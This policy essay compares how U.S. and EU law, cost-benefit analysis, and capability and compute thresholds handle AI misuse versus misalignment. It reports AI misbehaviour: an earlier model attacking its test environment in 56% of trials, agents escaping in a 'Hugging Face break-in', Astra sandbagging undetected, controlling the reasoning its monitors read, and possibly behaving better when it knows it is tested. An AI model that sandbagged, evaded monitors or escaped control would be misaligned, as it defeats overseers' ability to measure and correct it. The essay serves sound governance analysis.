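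In American law, the wording of a statute can decide whether scientific disagreement blocks a rule. The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency restrict fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a federal appeals court upheld limits on lead in gasoline, ruling that the agency could act on a significant risk without proof of actual harm. Four years later, the Supreme Court struck down a stricter workplace limit on benzene because the workplace safety agency had not first shown that the existing limit left a significant risk. That agency did not reissue the stricter limit until 1987.

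An AI law that required an agency to find a significant risk of loss of control could run into the same trouble as the benzene rule. Congress could avoid this by writing the duty into the statute. According to Linford (2026), in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge*, Anthropic has asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help improve future ones. Congress could impose such a wait without deciding which experts are right about the probability of disaster, but it would have to define "significantly more capable".

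## Do cost-benefit rules favour harms that have happened before?

If Congress left the details of an AI law to a federal agency, the agency would usually have to show that its rule's benefits justified the costs. This is easier when the harm has happened before, because analysts can start from recorded losses. Such records exist for terrorism and hacking, but no AI system has yet caused a loss of control, so cost-benefit rules might favor action on misuse over action on misalignment.

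### The American rules in force

Robinson's *Guidance Is Not Enough* traces the duty to President Clinton's Executive Order 12866, which has required agencies to assess the costs and benefits of major regulations since 1993. The general statute on rulemaking does not explicitly require this, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Federal Agency Rulemaking*. Rules with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more require the fullest analysis. Clark's *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (2025) confirmed that the Clinton order remains in force.

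Circular A-4 is the manual for these analyses. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which is part of the president's staff, issued it in 2003 and replaced it in November 2023. In January 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to reinstate the 2003 version, which it did on February 12. OMB had listed no replacement by late June 2026.

The 2003 circular lets agencies count the benefits of preventing harms that have never happened. They can use expert judgment where data are missing, and present scenarios without probabilities when the science is too uncertain. But the circular favours preventing harms that are close in time and place. Agencies must discount future effects at both 3% and 7% a year, according to *Accounting Methods under EO 14192* by OIRA, OMB's regulatory review office. At 7%, preventing a death in 20 years counts for about a quarter as much as preventing one today. Cordes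 (2026) explains in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* that the main analysis covers effects on American citizens and residents, and that agencies report effects abroad separately.

These rules bind federal agencies, but not Congress, state legislatures or companies, so they can't directly explain why existing state laws and company policies have clearer triggers for misuse. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the governor had requested, recommended that California's lawmakers draw on modeling, simulations and adversarial testing as well as observed harms.

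### Precaution in Europe

European Union law gives precaution more weight. The EU's treaties base environmental policy on the precautionary principle, and its courts also apply the principle to public health. In *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002), a European court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, although scientists had not proved that using the drug this way spread resistance to people. The court also said regulators may not act on a purely hypothetical risk. Under the European Commission's 2000 guidance on precaution, officials should examine costs and benefits, so EU and American practice differ in degree.

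The Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act came before negotiators added the rules on general-purpose models, and it did not weigh the costs and benefits of the Act's computing threshold. The later code of practice lists loss of control, along with weapons and cyberattacks, among the risks that developers must assess. This is consistent with the idea that precaution makes unprecedented harms easier to regulate, but one example is weak evidence.

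### What past attacks can tell an analyst

A past event can supply a base rate (how often such events happen), a loss figure, and an account of the steps that led to the harm. Most supply only some of these.

In September and October 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The Justice Department put the damage at more than $1 billion, and Schmitt and Zacchia (2012), in *Total Decontamination Cost of the Anthrax Letter Attacks*, estimated the cleanup alone at about $320 million. The FBI concluded that the attacker was Bruce Ivins, an Army anthrax researcher, although a scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. If the FBI is right, the attacker already had expert skills and a government laboratory, so the case helps to estimate the cost of a small attack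 but not how much a chatbot would help a novice.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, is closer to what policymakers fear. It had money and trained scientists, and it wanted to kill large numbers of people. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo, but it used a harmless vaccine strain and caused no known infections. Its attack on the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin in March 1995 eventually killed 14 people and injured thousands. The anthrax failure might show that practical difficulties protect the public even from a rich and determined group. Or the cult may have failed partly because it lacked competent advice, which an AI model could now provide. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models supports the first explanation for novices, but nobody can test whether better advice would have helped Aum succeed.

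NotPetya has the largest loss figure of the three. In June 2017, Russian military hackers hid malicious code in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. The code spread by itself to companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk, the drug maker Merck and even Russia's state oil company, Rosneft. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. Because the attackers were state professionals, this case too is poor evidence about novices, but it is better evidence of how much damage self-spreading software can do beyond its intended target.

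Ordinary cybercrime also has a base rate. Anterola and colleagues report that the FBI received 859,532 complaints in 2024, with losses of $16.6 billion. They treat the loss figure as a lower bound because it counts only losses that victims reported to the FBI. Their $500 billion baseline for global cybercrime is about 30 times as large. Even with plentiful data, an estimate of the harm AI adds depends heavily on which losses the analyst counts.

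### Break-even analysis

When analysts can't estimate the probability of a harm, they can use break-even analysis to calculate how likely the harm would have to be, or how far a rule would have to reduce its likelihood, for the rule's benefits to equal its costs. The 2003 circular recommends this method when important benefits are hard to quantify. The Transportation Security Administration used it for a 2016 rule on airport body scanners.

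Agencies use the value of a statistical life to compare deaths with dollars. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $137 to reduce their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death, the value the Department of Transportation used for 2024. The department raises this figure as prices and real earnings rise. If those increases have added 3.5% a year since 2024, the 2026 value is about $14.7 million.

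Now take a rule that costs $1 billion a year and is meant to prevent an attack that would kill one million Americans:

required cut in annual probability = annual cost ÷ (deaths × value per life)

$1 billion ÷ (1,000,000 × $13.7 million) ≈ 0.000073

The rule's benefits equal its costs if it cuts the annual probability of the attack by about 7 in 100,000. Valuing each life at $14.7 million barely changes the result. For the average American, the rule costs about $3 a year and reduces the annual risk of death by roughly 1 in 5 million.

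Whether a rule can achieve that cut depends on the starting risk. If the attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the rule has to remove about 7% of the risk. At 1 in 10,000, it has to remove 73%. At 1 in 20,000, even a rule that removed all of the risk would cost more than it was worth.

The table applies the same method to the three precedents, using loss figures that are not adjusted for inflation.

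| Event prevented | Approximate loss | How often a $1 billion-a-year rule must prevent one |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo subway attack | $190 million, counting only the 14 deaths | Five times a year |
| Anthrax letters | $1 billion | Once a year |
| NotPetya | $10 billion | Once every 10 years |
| Attack killing one million Americans | $13.7 trillion | Once every 13,700 years |

To justify its cost, the rule would have to prevent an attack much worse than the anthrax letters, the Tokyo attack or any other biological or chemical terrorist attack so far. The loss figure is at least realistic, since COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, but the probability can't be determined from history. By the formula for clean trials, 80 years without such an attack are compatible with an annual probability as high as 3.7%, about 500 times the break-even figure. Showing from experience alone that the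 probability was below 7 in 100,000 would take about 41,000 years without such an attack. This calculation also assumes that the risk is constant, and AI may be changing it.

The circular's focus on Americans also increases the required reduction in risk. If a pandemic killed a million people spread evenly across the world, about 42,000 of them would be American. If only those deaths counted, the rule would have to cut the annual probability by about 1.7 in 1,000, which is 24 times as much as if all the deaths counted.

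### Objections to the method

An official who wants a rule can call a break-even probability of 7 in 100,000 plausible, and nobody can prove otherwise. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012, defends break-even analysis in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014), arguing that agencies can often set an upper or lower bound on a benefit even when they can't give a single estimate, and that a bound may be enough to decide. Break-even analysis can also count against a rule. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), John Mueller and Mark Stewart calculated that, to pay for itself, the increase in American homeland security spending after 2001 would have to prevent more than four attacks a day on the scale of the failed 2010 Times Square bombing. The method helps less when the bounds are far apart. If credible estimates of the annual probability of an AI catastrophe run from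 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100, then 7 in 100,000 lies between them, and the analysis can't show whether the rule is worth its cost.

A second problem is that extreme losses can outweigh everything else in the calculation. If the feared outcome is the death of every American, a rule costing $1 billion breaks even at a probability of about 1 in 5 million a year. Almost any disaster scenario could meet that standard, including one in which the rule itself causes the disaster by giving a less careful developer the lead. The economist Martin Weitzman, writing about climate change in 2009, showed that the expected loss can be infinite when the worst outcomes are not rare enough. The result of the analysis then depends on where the analyst caps the loss.

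A good reason to use a cap is that the value of a statistical life is based on what people pay to avoid small risks. Multiplying it by the whole population gives about $4.7 quadrillion, roughly 150 times the country's annual output, which no one could pay. Analysts can also repeat the calculation without the worst outcomes. If preventing a million deaths is enough to justify a rule's cost, the calculation doesn't have to include extinction.

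The simple calculation also leaves out the benefits of AI. Suppose the rule delays useful models and so causes 1,000 deaths a year that better medicine would have prevented. Those deaths add $13.7 billion to the rule's annual cost and raise the required cut in probability from 7 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. Such losses should therefore be counted, and agencies are already directed to consider a rule's harmful side effects under the circular. Officials can also ignore the benefits of regulation. Farber (2026), in *Regulatory Blind Spots*, argues that Trump's agencies overlook key benefits of the regulations they are rolling back.

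### Does precedent separate misuse from misalignment?

The break-even formula gives the same answer whether a terrorist or a misaligned system causes the million deaths. In a related calculation, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones estimates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth more to the average person than a year of GDP per person. Most versions of his model justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, even without counting future generations. But the results depend on how much the spending reduces the risk, which nobody has measured.

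Neither an AI-assisted attack that kills a million people nor loss of control has a base rate, so analysts would have to borrow a loss figure for each from another event. They could use COVID-19 for a biological attack, and NotPetya for either criminal malware or an AI system that copied itself across the internet against its developer's wishes. By late 2026, misalignment also had minor precedents, such as the Hugging Face break-in. The main difference in precedent is between ordinary cybercrime, which has happened many times, and unprecedented catastrophes from either misuse or misalignment.

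Misuse does have a clearer causal path to harm, since analysts know the stages of a biological attack better than the steps to loss of control. Anterola and colleagues did not use expected harm to set their threshold for AI that automates AI research, because this capability has no single path to harm and could worsen several other risks, including loss of control. Their threshold instead depends on whether a model breaks the trend in the rate of AI progress.

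A causal story can partly replace a base rate, but it can also create false confidence. In 1975, before any large American nuclear plant had melted down, the government's Reactor Safety Study combined the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators to estimate that a reactor's core had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of melting each year. Reviewers concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down the next year. Uplift trials provide a few of the equivalent rates for biological attacks, but no one has comparable rates for misalignment.

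An agency also has to estimate how much risk its rule would remove, which is difficult even for misuse. Anterola and colleagues multiply expected harm by a factor for how a company releases its model. The factor is 1 for public access, lower for access limited to trusted users, and possibly above 1 for published weights. If trusted access had a factor of 0.3, moving a model from public to trusted access would cut expected harm by 70%. But they say these factors have the weakest evidence of any part of their risk model. For a rule on misalignment, an agency could test whether monitoring catches planted misbehavior, but it would still have to guess how closely that resembled real misalignment.

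The clearest advantage for misuse in current federal policy is an exemption for security rules, which has little to do with precedent. Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025), requires agencies to identify ten regulations for repeal whenever they propose a new one and to offset the new rule's costs, but it exempts rules on national and homeland security. Under Clark's guidance, an agency claiming the exemption must show through cost-benefit analysis that security is the rule's primary direct benefit. For most binding rules, OIRA must also agree that there is good cause to skip the usual public comment. A rule against terrorists or hostile states would probably meet the first condition more easily than one about AI agents that misreport their work. An agency could claim the exemption for a rule on loss of control, but it would have to persuade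 OIRA that a company's failure to control its own model was mainly a security problem.

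## Do capability thresholds already cover misaligned systems?

A misaligned AI system could cause a catastrophe only if it were capable of one. To black out a city by hacking, for example, it would have to be able to break into the power company's computers, and a criminal using the system would need it to have the same skill. A regulator might therefore be able to set the threshold on that skill and ignore the system's dispositions. A limit on how much gunpowder a shop may store similarly reduces the harm from both arsonists and stray sparks.

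This is the argument for actor-agnostic thresholds. The main thresholds in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) follow a similar logic. Each is the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm along a path the company has identified.

The claim that a catastrophe requires dangerous capabilities has exceptions. For example, a model that already runs a water treatment plant could poison the supply without hacking anything, and a test of hacking skill would not flag it. The argument also depends on two less certain assumptions, that tests will find the dangerous capability and that the resulting duty will protect against both a criminal using the model and the model itself.

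### Which thresholds mention an attacker

The table quotes the main thresholds. OpenAI applied its April 2025 wording to Astra in September 2026. The table takes Google DeepMind's September 2025 wording and Anthropic's April 2026 wording from Anterola and colleagues. It omits Anthropic's upper biological threshold, which the company has since revised.

| Threshold | Key wording | Mentions a person who gets help? |
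|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology, High | Assists "novice" actors | Yes |
| OpenAI, biology, Critical | Can "enable an expert", or does the full work "without human intervention" | In the first half only |
| OpenAI, cyber, High | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | No |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Exploits unknown flaws "without human intervention", or attacks from "a high level desired goal" | No |
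| OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical | "fully automated AI R&D" | No |
| Google DeepMind, weapons | "low to medium resourced actors" | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" | Implied by "uplift" |
| Google DeepMind, AI research | "used to accelerate AI development" | No |
| Anthropic, biology, lower | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | Yes |
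| Anthropic, AI research | "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities" | No |

Biological thresholds mostly describe a human attacker, probably because someone still has to do the laboratory work. Thresholds for AI research describe no attacker. The companies differ on hacking. OpenAI's wording fits a model that attacks on its own, but Google DeepMind puts its cyber threshold under misuse, which it defines as harm by "threat actors". Anthropic has no cyber threshold.

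### Capabilities that could undermine human control

Some capabilities matter mainly because a misaligned system could use them to escape oversight. OpenAI lists several of these as "research categories", which have no High or Critical level. They include a system's ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, to survive and copy itself while resisting shutdown, and to undermine safeguards, for example by deceiving its overseers or planting weaknesses in safety code.

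OpenAI gives a capability a full threshold only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for severe harm. In April 2025, OpenAI split up its model autonomy category. It kept self-improvement as a full category and moved long-range autonomy and self-replication to the research list, because it considered its accounts of how they would cause harm too immature. This is direct evidence that legibility affected which risks got thresholds, though it comes from one company's explanation of its own decision.

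OpenAI defines the undermining of safeguards as both an "ability and propensity", so its framework does include disposition. But OpenAI is required to act on evidence of it only if the model is also High or Critical in one of the fully tracked areas, in which case OpenAI must show that its safeguards would still work despite that evidence.

Google DeepMind added a lower tier of "tracked" levels to its framework in April 2026. One covers stealth and situational awareness, roughly a model's ability to get around oversight and understand its own circumstances. A model that reaches this level can still be released if the company judges it "very unlikely to possess the propensities" needed for significant harm. A capability triggers the level, but a judgment about the model's disposition can be enough to meet the requirement for deployment.

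### Measuring the automation of AI research

Automated AI research is the clearest example of a capability threshold that doesn't involve a human attacker. Anterola and colleagues say it is not a misuse risk. They worry that AI systems could speed up progress so much that defenses fall behind and new models become harder to understand, making loss of control more likely.

The three companies describe this speed-up differently. Anthropic's threshold requires two years of normal AI progress to happen in one year, plausibly because of automated research. OpenAI's Critical threshold covers a model that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time similar progress took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. Google DeepMind refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and gives no number.

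Anterola and colleagues show that the first two can amount to the same thing. If the normal rate of progress is *r* per year, a year at double the rate adds an extra *r*. At five times the rate, *m* months add:

(5*r* − *r*) × *m*/12 = *rm*/3

This equals *r* when *m* is 3, so three months at five times the normal rate add as much extra progress as a year at double the rate. Their common threshold is therefore a model that makes progress at least five times as fast as the trend for at least three months. Google DeepMind's wording is loose enough to include this threshold too.

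To apply the threshold, an auditor first needs a measure of progress. Anterola and colleagues propose the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI built by combining many benchmarks into one score. Epoch can add harder benchmarks as models master the old ones, so the index can keep rising.

The auditor then fits a trend line to a company's past scores from a fixed period, such as 2018 to 2024. If the period were extended to include newer scores, a steady acceleration would also raise the trend, and a break might never appear.

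Finally, the auditor compares the company's newest leading model with an earlier one:

rate = (new score − old score) ÷ years between releases

A model crosses the threshold if this rate is at least five times the trend and the two releases are at least three months apart. If the previous model is too recent, the auditor uses an older one.

Anterola and colleagues tried this on Claude Mythos Preview, which scored about 161 in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored about 145 in November 2025, 134 days earlier. That 16-point gain is a rate of 43.6 points a year, 2.66 times the trend of 16.4. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to cross the threshold.

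A rate of 2.66 is higher than the doubling in Anthropic's threshold. But Anthropic means a doubling over a year, plausibly caused by automation, while this comparison covers about four months and doesn't identify a cause. A company might have progressed faster because it bought more chips. Anterola and colleagues reply that faster progress is a reason for extra safeguards whatever caused it.

The method has other gaps. A company could progress at four times the trend for years without crossing the threshold, even though one year at that speed would add three times the extra progress Anthropic's wording requires. A company can also lower its measured rate by delaying a release. On the trend used for Mythos Preview, a 21-point gain crosses the threshold if the new model comes out after three months but not after four. Anterola and colleagues suggest that outside auditors may have to look at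 models before release to prevent this. By design, the threshold also detects faster progress only after it has happened.

Even so, they could set a numerical threshold for AI research, though they had found too little evidence to set one for biological weapons. This is a problem for the claim that misuse is the measurable risk, because the danger from AI research involves no attacker, while biological weapons are the danger policymakers mention most.

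The comparison is somewhat uneven, though, because the two thresholds measure different kinds of things. For biology, Anterola and colleagues wanted a number tied to the chance of a successful attack, while for AI research they gave up on modeling harm and measured speed. They could have set a biological limit just as easily by choosing a score on a virology test, but that would not have shown how much more likely an attack had become. Speed doesn't measure misalignment either, because a perfectly obedient model could also accelerate research. The result therefore weakens the claim that misuse is easy to measure but does little to show that misalignment is measurable.

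Outsiders have also done less to check companies' findings about AI research. According to the forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 listed outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity but none for self-improvement. The post also objects that OpenAI has never defined the "superhuman research-scientist" agent, which would be another sign of the Critical level.

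### One finding, two dangers

Most AI thresholds require safeguards around a capability rather than limiting the capability itself. A limit would reduce the harm from both misuse and misalignment, but safeguards have to suit the specific danger. Screening users, for example, can stop people who intend harm, but it doesn't address a misaligned system.

Astra is a useful example because OpenAI has described its safeguards in some detail. In tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them to run commands on the host computer. After rating the model Critical, OpenAI said it had to address severe harm both from malicious people using the model and from the model itself taking unauthorized actions.

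Refusals work mainly against people who ask a model for help with a crime. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks. But a misaligned model may attack a computer without being asked to, while doing a task that looked harmless when a user requested it. Training a model to refuse harmful requests might also make it less likely to take harmful steps on its own, but a high refusal rate doesn't show that the training had this effect.

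Customer checks do even less about the model itself. Anterola and colleagues assume in their illustrative cost model that limiting a model like Mythos Preview to vetted customers would cut the extra harm from cybercrime by more than 99%, to about $320 million a year. They assume the checks would be least effective against state hackers, who can pose as legitimate businesses. The checks would not stop a misaligned model working for a vetted hospital or bank.

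Protecting a model's weights helps against both misuse and misalignment, as Google DeepMind notes, because it makes it harder for a thief to steal the model and for the model to copy itself elsewhere. It may work less well against the model, since a thief starts outside the company's network, while a model that writes the company's code may already have access to parts of that network. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, describes a higher security standard that adds protection against insiders, although the company introduced it to address misuse.

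By contrast, limits on internal use, such as isolating a model, restricting its network access and monitoring its activity, are among the main defenses against the model itself but do little about an outside criminal once the model is on sale. In August 2026, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the work if they couldn't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false, but a fast-moving agent could do a lot of damage in that hour.

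The burdens also fall on different people. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI accepted that its restrictions would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing their own weaknesses. Internal monitoring slows the company's own research, and OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

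OpenAI's framework lists five arguments the company could make that a possibly misaligned model is safe: it cannot act alone, it has good values, it follows instructions reliably, it works under effective oversight, or it lacks the permissions to do harm. The first argument mostly fails for a model that attacks well-protected systems without human help. Unlike the arguments from oversight and permissions, those from good values and reliable obedience require measuring the model's dispositions, which capability thresholds were meant to avoid.

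OpenAI relied partly on Astra's disposition. It built simulated tests from the hardest tasks in the exercise that had led to the Hugging Face break-in, and gave the model a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, attempted an attack in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but as with other tests of this kind, the model might have behaved better because it recognized that it was being tested.

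### Duties that begin too late

A criminal can't easily use a model that its developer hasn't released, so it makes sense for most duties against misuse to begin at release. When a model reaches a misuse threshold, Google DeepMind requires safeguards on its use only if the model is deployed externally, though it also requires security for the weights. Anterola and colleagues make a similar assumption when they estimate that a model used only inside its developer causes less than $10 million a year in extra harm. They count harm from insiders, hackers and thieves, but not from a model acting by itself.

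A misaligned model can do harm as soon as it has access to tools. Google DeepMind's rules for AI research reflect this by covering high-risk internal use as well as release, though they don't require the same safeguards on use during further development. AI Lab Watch points out that cybersecurity is the only category in which OpenAI's High level triggers safeguards against misalignment. Those safeguards are required for large-scale internal use. A High rating for self-improvement triggers only security controls, even though OpenAI links that category to keeping human control of AI.

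The Hugging Face break-in exposed this gap in timing. OpenAI later concluded from tests that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. But the agents were taking part in an internal evaluation, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its monitoring did not then cover every internal run in which models used tools. Capability testing itself creates some of the gap, because testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses to find out what help a criminal could get from it. This removes one of the safeguards from a model they suspect is dangerous.

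OpenAI had not rated any model Critical when the break-in happened. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if escaping onto the internet and attacking another company did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how its threshold worked. Fortune also reports the view that a model might have to find a more serious flaw to qualify, such as one giving deep control of an operating system. The threshold's wording partly supports that view, since it refers to flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems. But a threshold written for the worst attacks can fail to cover a model that carries out smaller ones.

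If a model is rated Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. With Astra, OpenAI paused only some of the work and continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. It restarted a large training run on August 28, four days before it formally rated the model Critical and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI therefore decided for itself how much of the work had to stop and when it could resume.

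OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes a duty that would begin earlier. Companies would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The duty would apply at this stage of development whether or not a test had found a particular capability.

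Across the industry, safeguards against loss of control were much less developed than the thresholds that might trigger them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from established risk management. They called the measures against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped" because companies mostly described open research questions instead of steps they would take. They assessed companies' written commitments, not their conduct, and did so before the 2026 changes at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

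### When a model hides what it can do

Even a well-designed duty won't take effect if the model does worse on the test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. Unlike a criminal who plans to use a model, a misaligned model can influence how it performs in the developer's tests, so the threshold could fail when the developer most needs it.

Suppose a rule applies when a model completes a simulated attack in at least half of its tries. If a model could succeed in 60% of its tries but deliberately failed half of those it could complete, it would score 30% and stay below the threshold.

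OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could deliberately underperform without its monitors noticing. The model did this when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring, so the finding shows a capability, not a tendency to do it unprompted. OpenAI also found that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling the written reasoning that monitors read.

Under OpenAI's framework, testers should either overcome sandbagging or use a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do. In the example, testers who thought the model might be hiding half of its successes would double its score to 60%, and the rule would apply. But they would be guessing the size of the correction, and if they always guessed high enough to cover possible sandbagging, almost every advanced model could end up over the threshold.

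Sandbagging matters less for automated AI research than for hacking. To judge whether a model has reached the AI research thresholds, Google DeepMind may look at how much its own research has sped up, as well as at test results. A model that holds back its research skills isn't speeding up research, so the undetected skills have less effect, at least until the model starts using them. But a model that hides its hacking skill during testing could use it in a single attack before anyone has applied the safeguards.

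## Can training-compute thresholds avoid choosing between risks?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It depends on the developer's chips and how long they ran, so a model can't change it by hiding its hacking skill during a test. The number is also the same whether a criminal or the model itself might later cause harm. A compute threshold therefore looks like a way to cover misuse and misalignment without deciding which matters more.

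Another attraction of compute thresholds is that duties based on them can begin on the first day of training, while many duties based on capability tests begin only at release. A developer chooses the size of its model and the amount of training data in advance, so it knows roughly how much compute it will use before there is anything to test.

### Counting operations

Analysts estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

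training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the learned numbers in a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more per parameter to work out how to adjust it.

A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>), or 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, operations to train. That is above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> and below the 10<sup>26</sup> in American state laws. The example resembles the largest version of Llama 3.1, for which Meta reported 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 2024. A model of this size would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10<sup>26</sup>.

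Reaching the European threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations costs about $14 million, while reaching 10<sup>26</sup> costs about $140 million. These estimates assume a chip that performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, which is roughly right for a leading chip of 2024. At that speed, 10<sup>25</sup> operations take about seven million chip-hours. A well-funded startup could cross the European threshold in a single training run.

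### The numbers in law

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold, which was higher than the training compute of any model publicly known at the time. The order also set a threshold of 10<sup>23</sup>, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Even the first American compute threshold was not neutral between risks, because its drafters wanted earlier warning of biological danger.

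| Rule | Compute line | What crossing it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10<sup>26</sup>, or 10<sup>23</sup> for biological sequence data | Reports to the government on training, security and test results | Revoked by President Trump in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> | Notice to the European Commission, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports | Duties in force since August 2025 |
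| California's SB 1047 | 10<sup>26</sup>, plus a cost above $100 million | Safety plans and the ability to shut the model down | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> | Public safety documents and incident reports, with more duties for large companies | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10<sup>26</sup> | Similar to California | Begins on January 1, 2027 |

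Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

In the EU, a model that crosses the compute threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk", though its developer can try to rebut this. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its test results or number of users.

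California's threshold is harder to change. SB 1047 would have let a new state agency set the compute figure from 2027, according to a California Assembly analysis. The drafters of SB 53 first gave the attorney general power to adjust which developers the law covered, then removed it. According to the Assembly's analysis of SB 53, they replaced it with annual recommendations from the state's Department of Technology, which the legislature can ignore.

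### The case for a first filter

In the best-known defense of these thresholds, the 2024 paper *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that regulators should use compute to identify models that deserve a closer look, but should not use it alone to decide what precautions a developer must take. More compute generally makes models more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. Developers can calculate the amount of training compute early, and outsiders can check it against records of chip use.

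A filter of this kind can tolerate some mistakes. If it catches a harmless model, the developer has to notify a regulator and run some tests, which is far less burdensome than a ban. Missing a dangerous model that falls below the threshold is a more serious error, because the rules may not require anyone to test it. Most objections to compute thresholds concern these missed models.

Better algorithms let developers get the same capability from fewer operations. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its V3 model in December 2024, five months after Llama 3.1. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Applying the rule of thumb to the active parameters gives about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is less than a tenth of Llama's total and below the European threshold. DeepSeek nonetheless reported that V3's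 base model beat Llama's on most benchmarks.

Legal thresholds based on training compute do not count compute used after training. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. The 400-billion-parameter model will therefore have used as much compute as its training did once it has processed 45 trillion tokens for its users. Yet this compute can often make a model more effective, if the developer lets it reason for longer or runs many copies on one problem. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

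A developer can also get more capability from a model than its training compute would indicate by using distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's answers. New York's original act covered models distilled from a frontier model, but Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended version dropped this clause along with a $100 million cost test.

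Training compute is also only loosely related to any particular danger. A small model trained on viral genomes might help a weapon-maker more than a huge one trained on poetry, which is presumably why the 2023 order set a lower threshold for models trained on biological data. Compute is even less closely related to misalignment. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it was less honest than its predecessor, a difference that measuring compute would not have revealed.

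### Should the line rise or fall?

Over time, a fixed threshold means something different for each risk. Suppose a model needs 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to give serious help with a biological weapon, and better algorithms cut the requirement to a third each year. A year later a developer could produce the same capability with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and after a little over three years with 10<sup>25</sup>. A terrorist could still use such a model even if much better ones existed, so lawmakers would have to lower the threshold every year to keep covering it.

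New abilities to escape human control, on the other hand, will probably appear first in the most advanced models. A lawmaker who worries mainly about those abilities would want the threshold to rise as the most advanced models use more training compute, so that regulators could concentrate on a few developers. A lawmaker who wants to protect startups would also want it to rise. Lawmakers can set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> without ranking the risks, but they have to rank them when they decide how to update it.

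When California passed SB 53, law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) predicted that more models could cross the law's training-compute threshold as computing technology advanced and investment continued. The opposite problem has since appeared.

### Anthropic's disclosure

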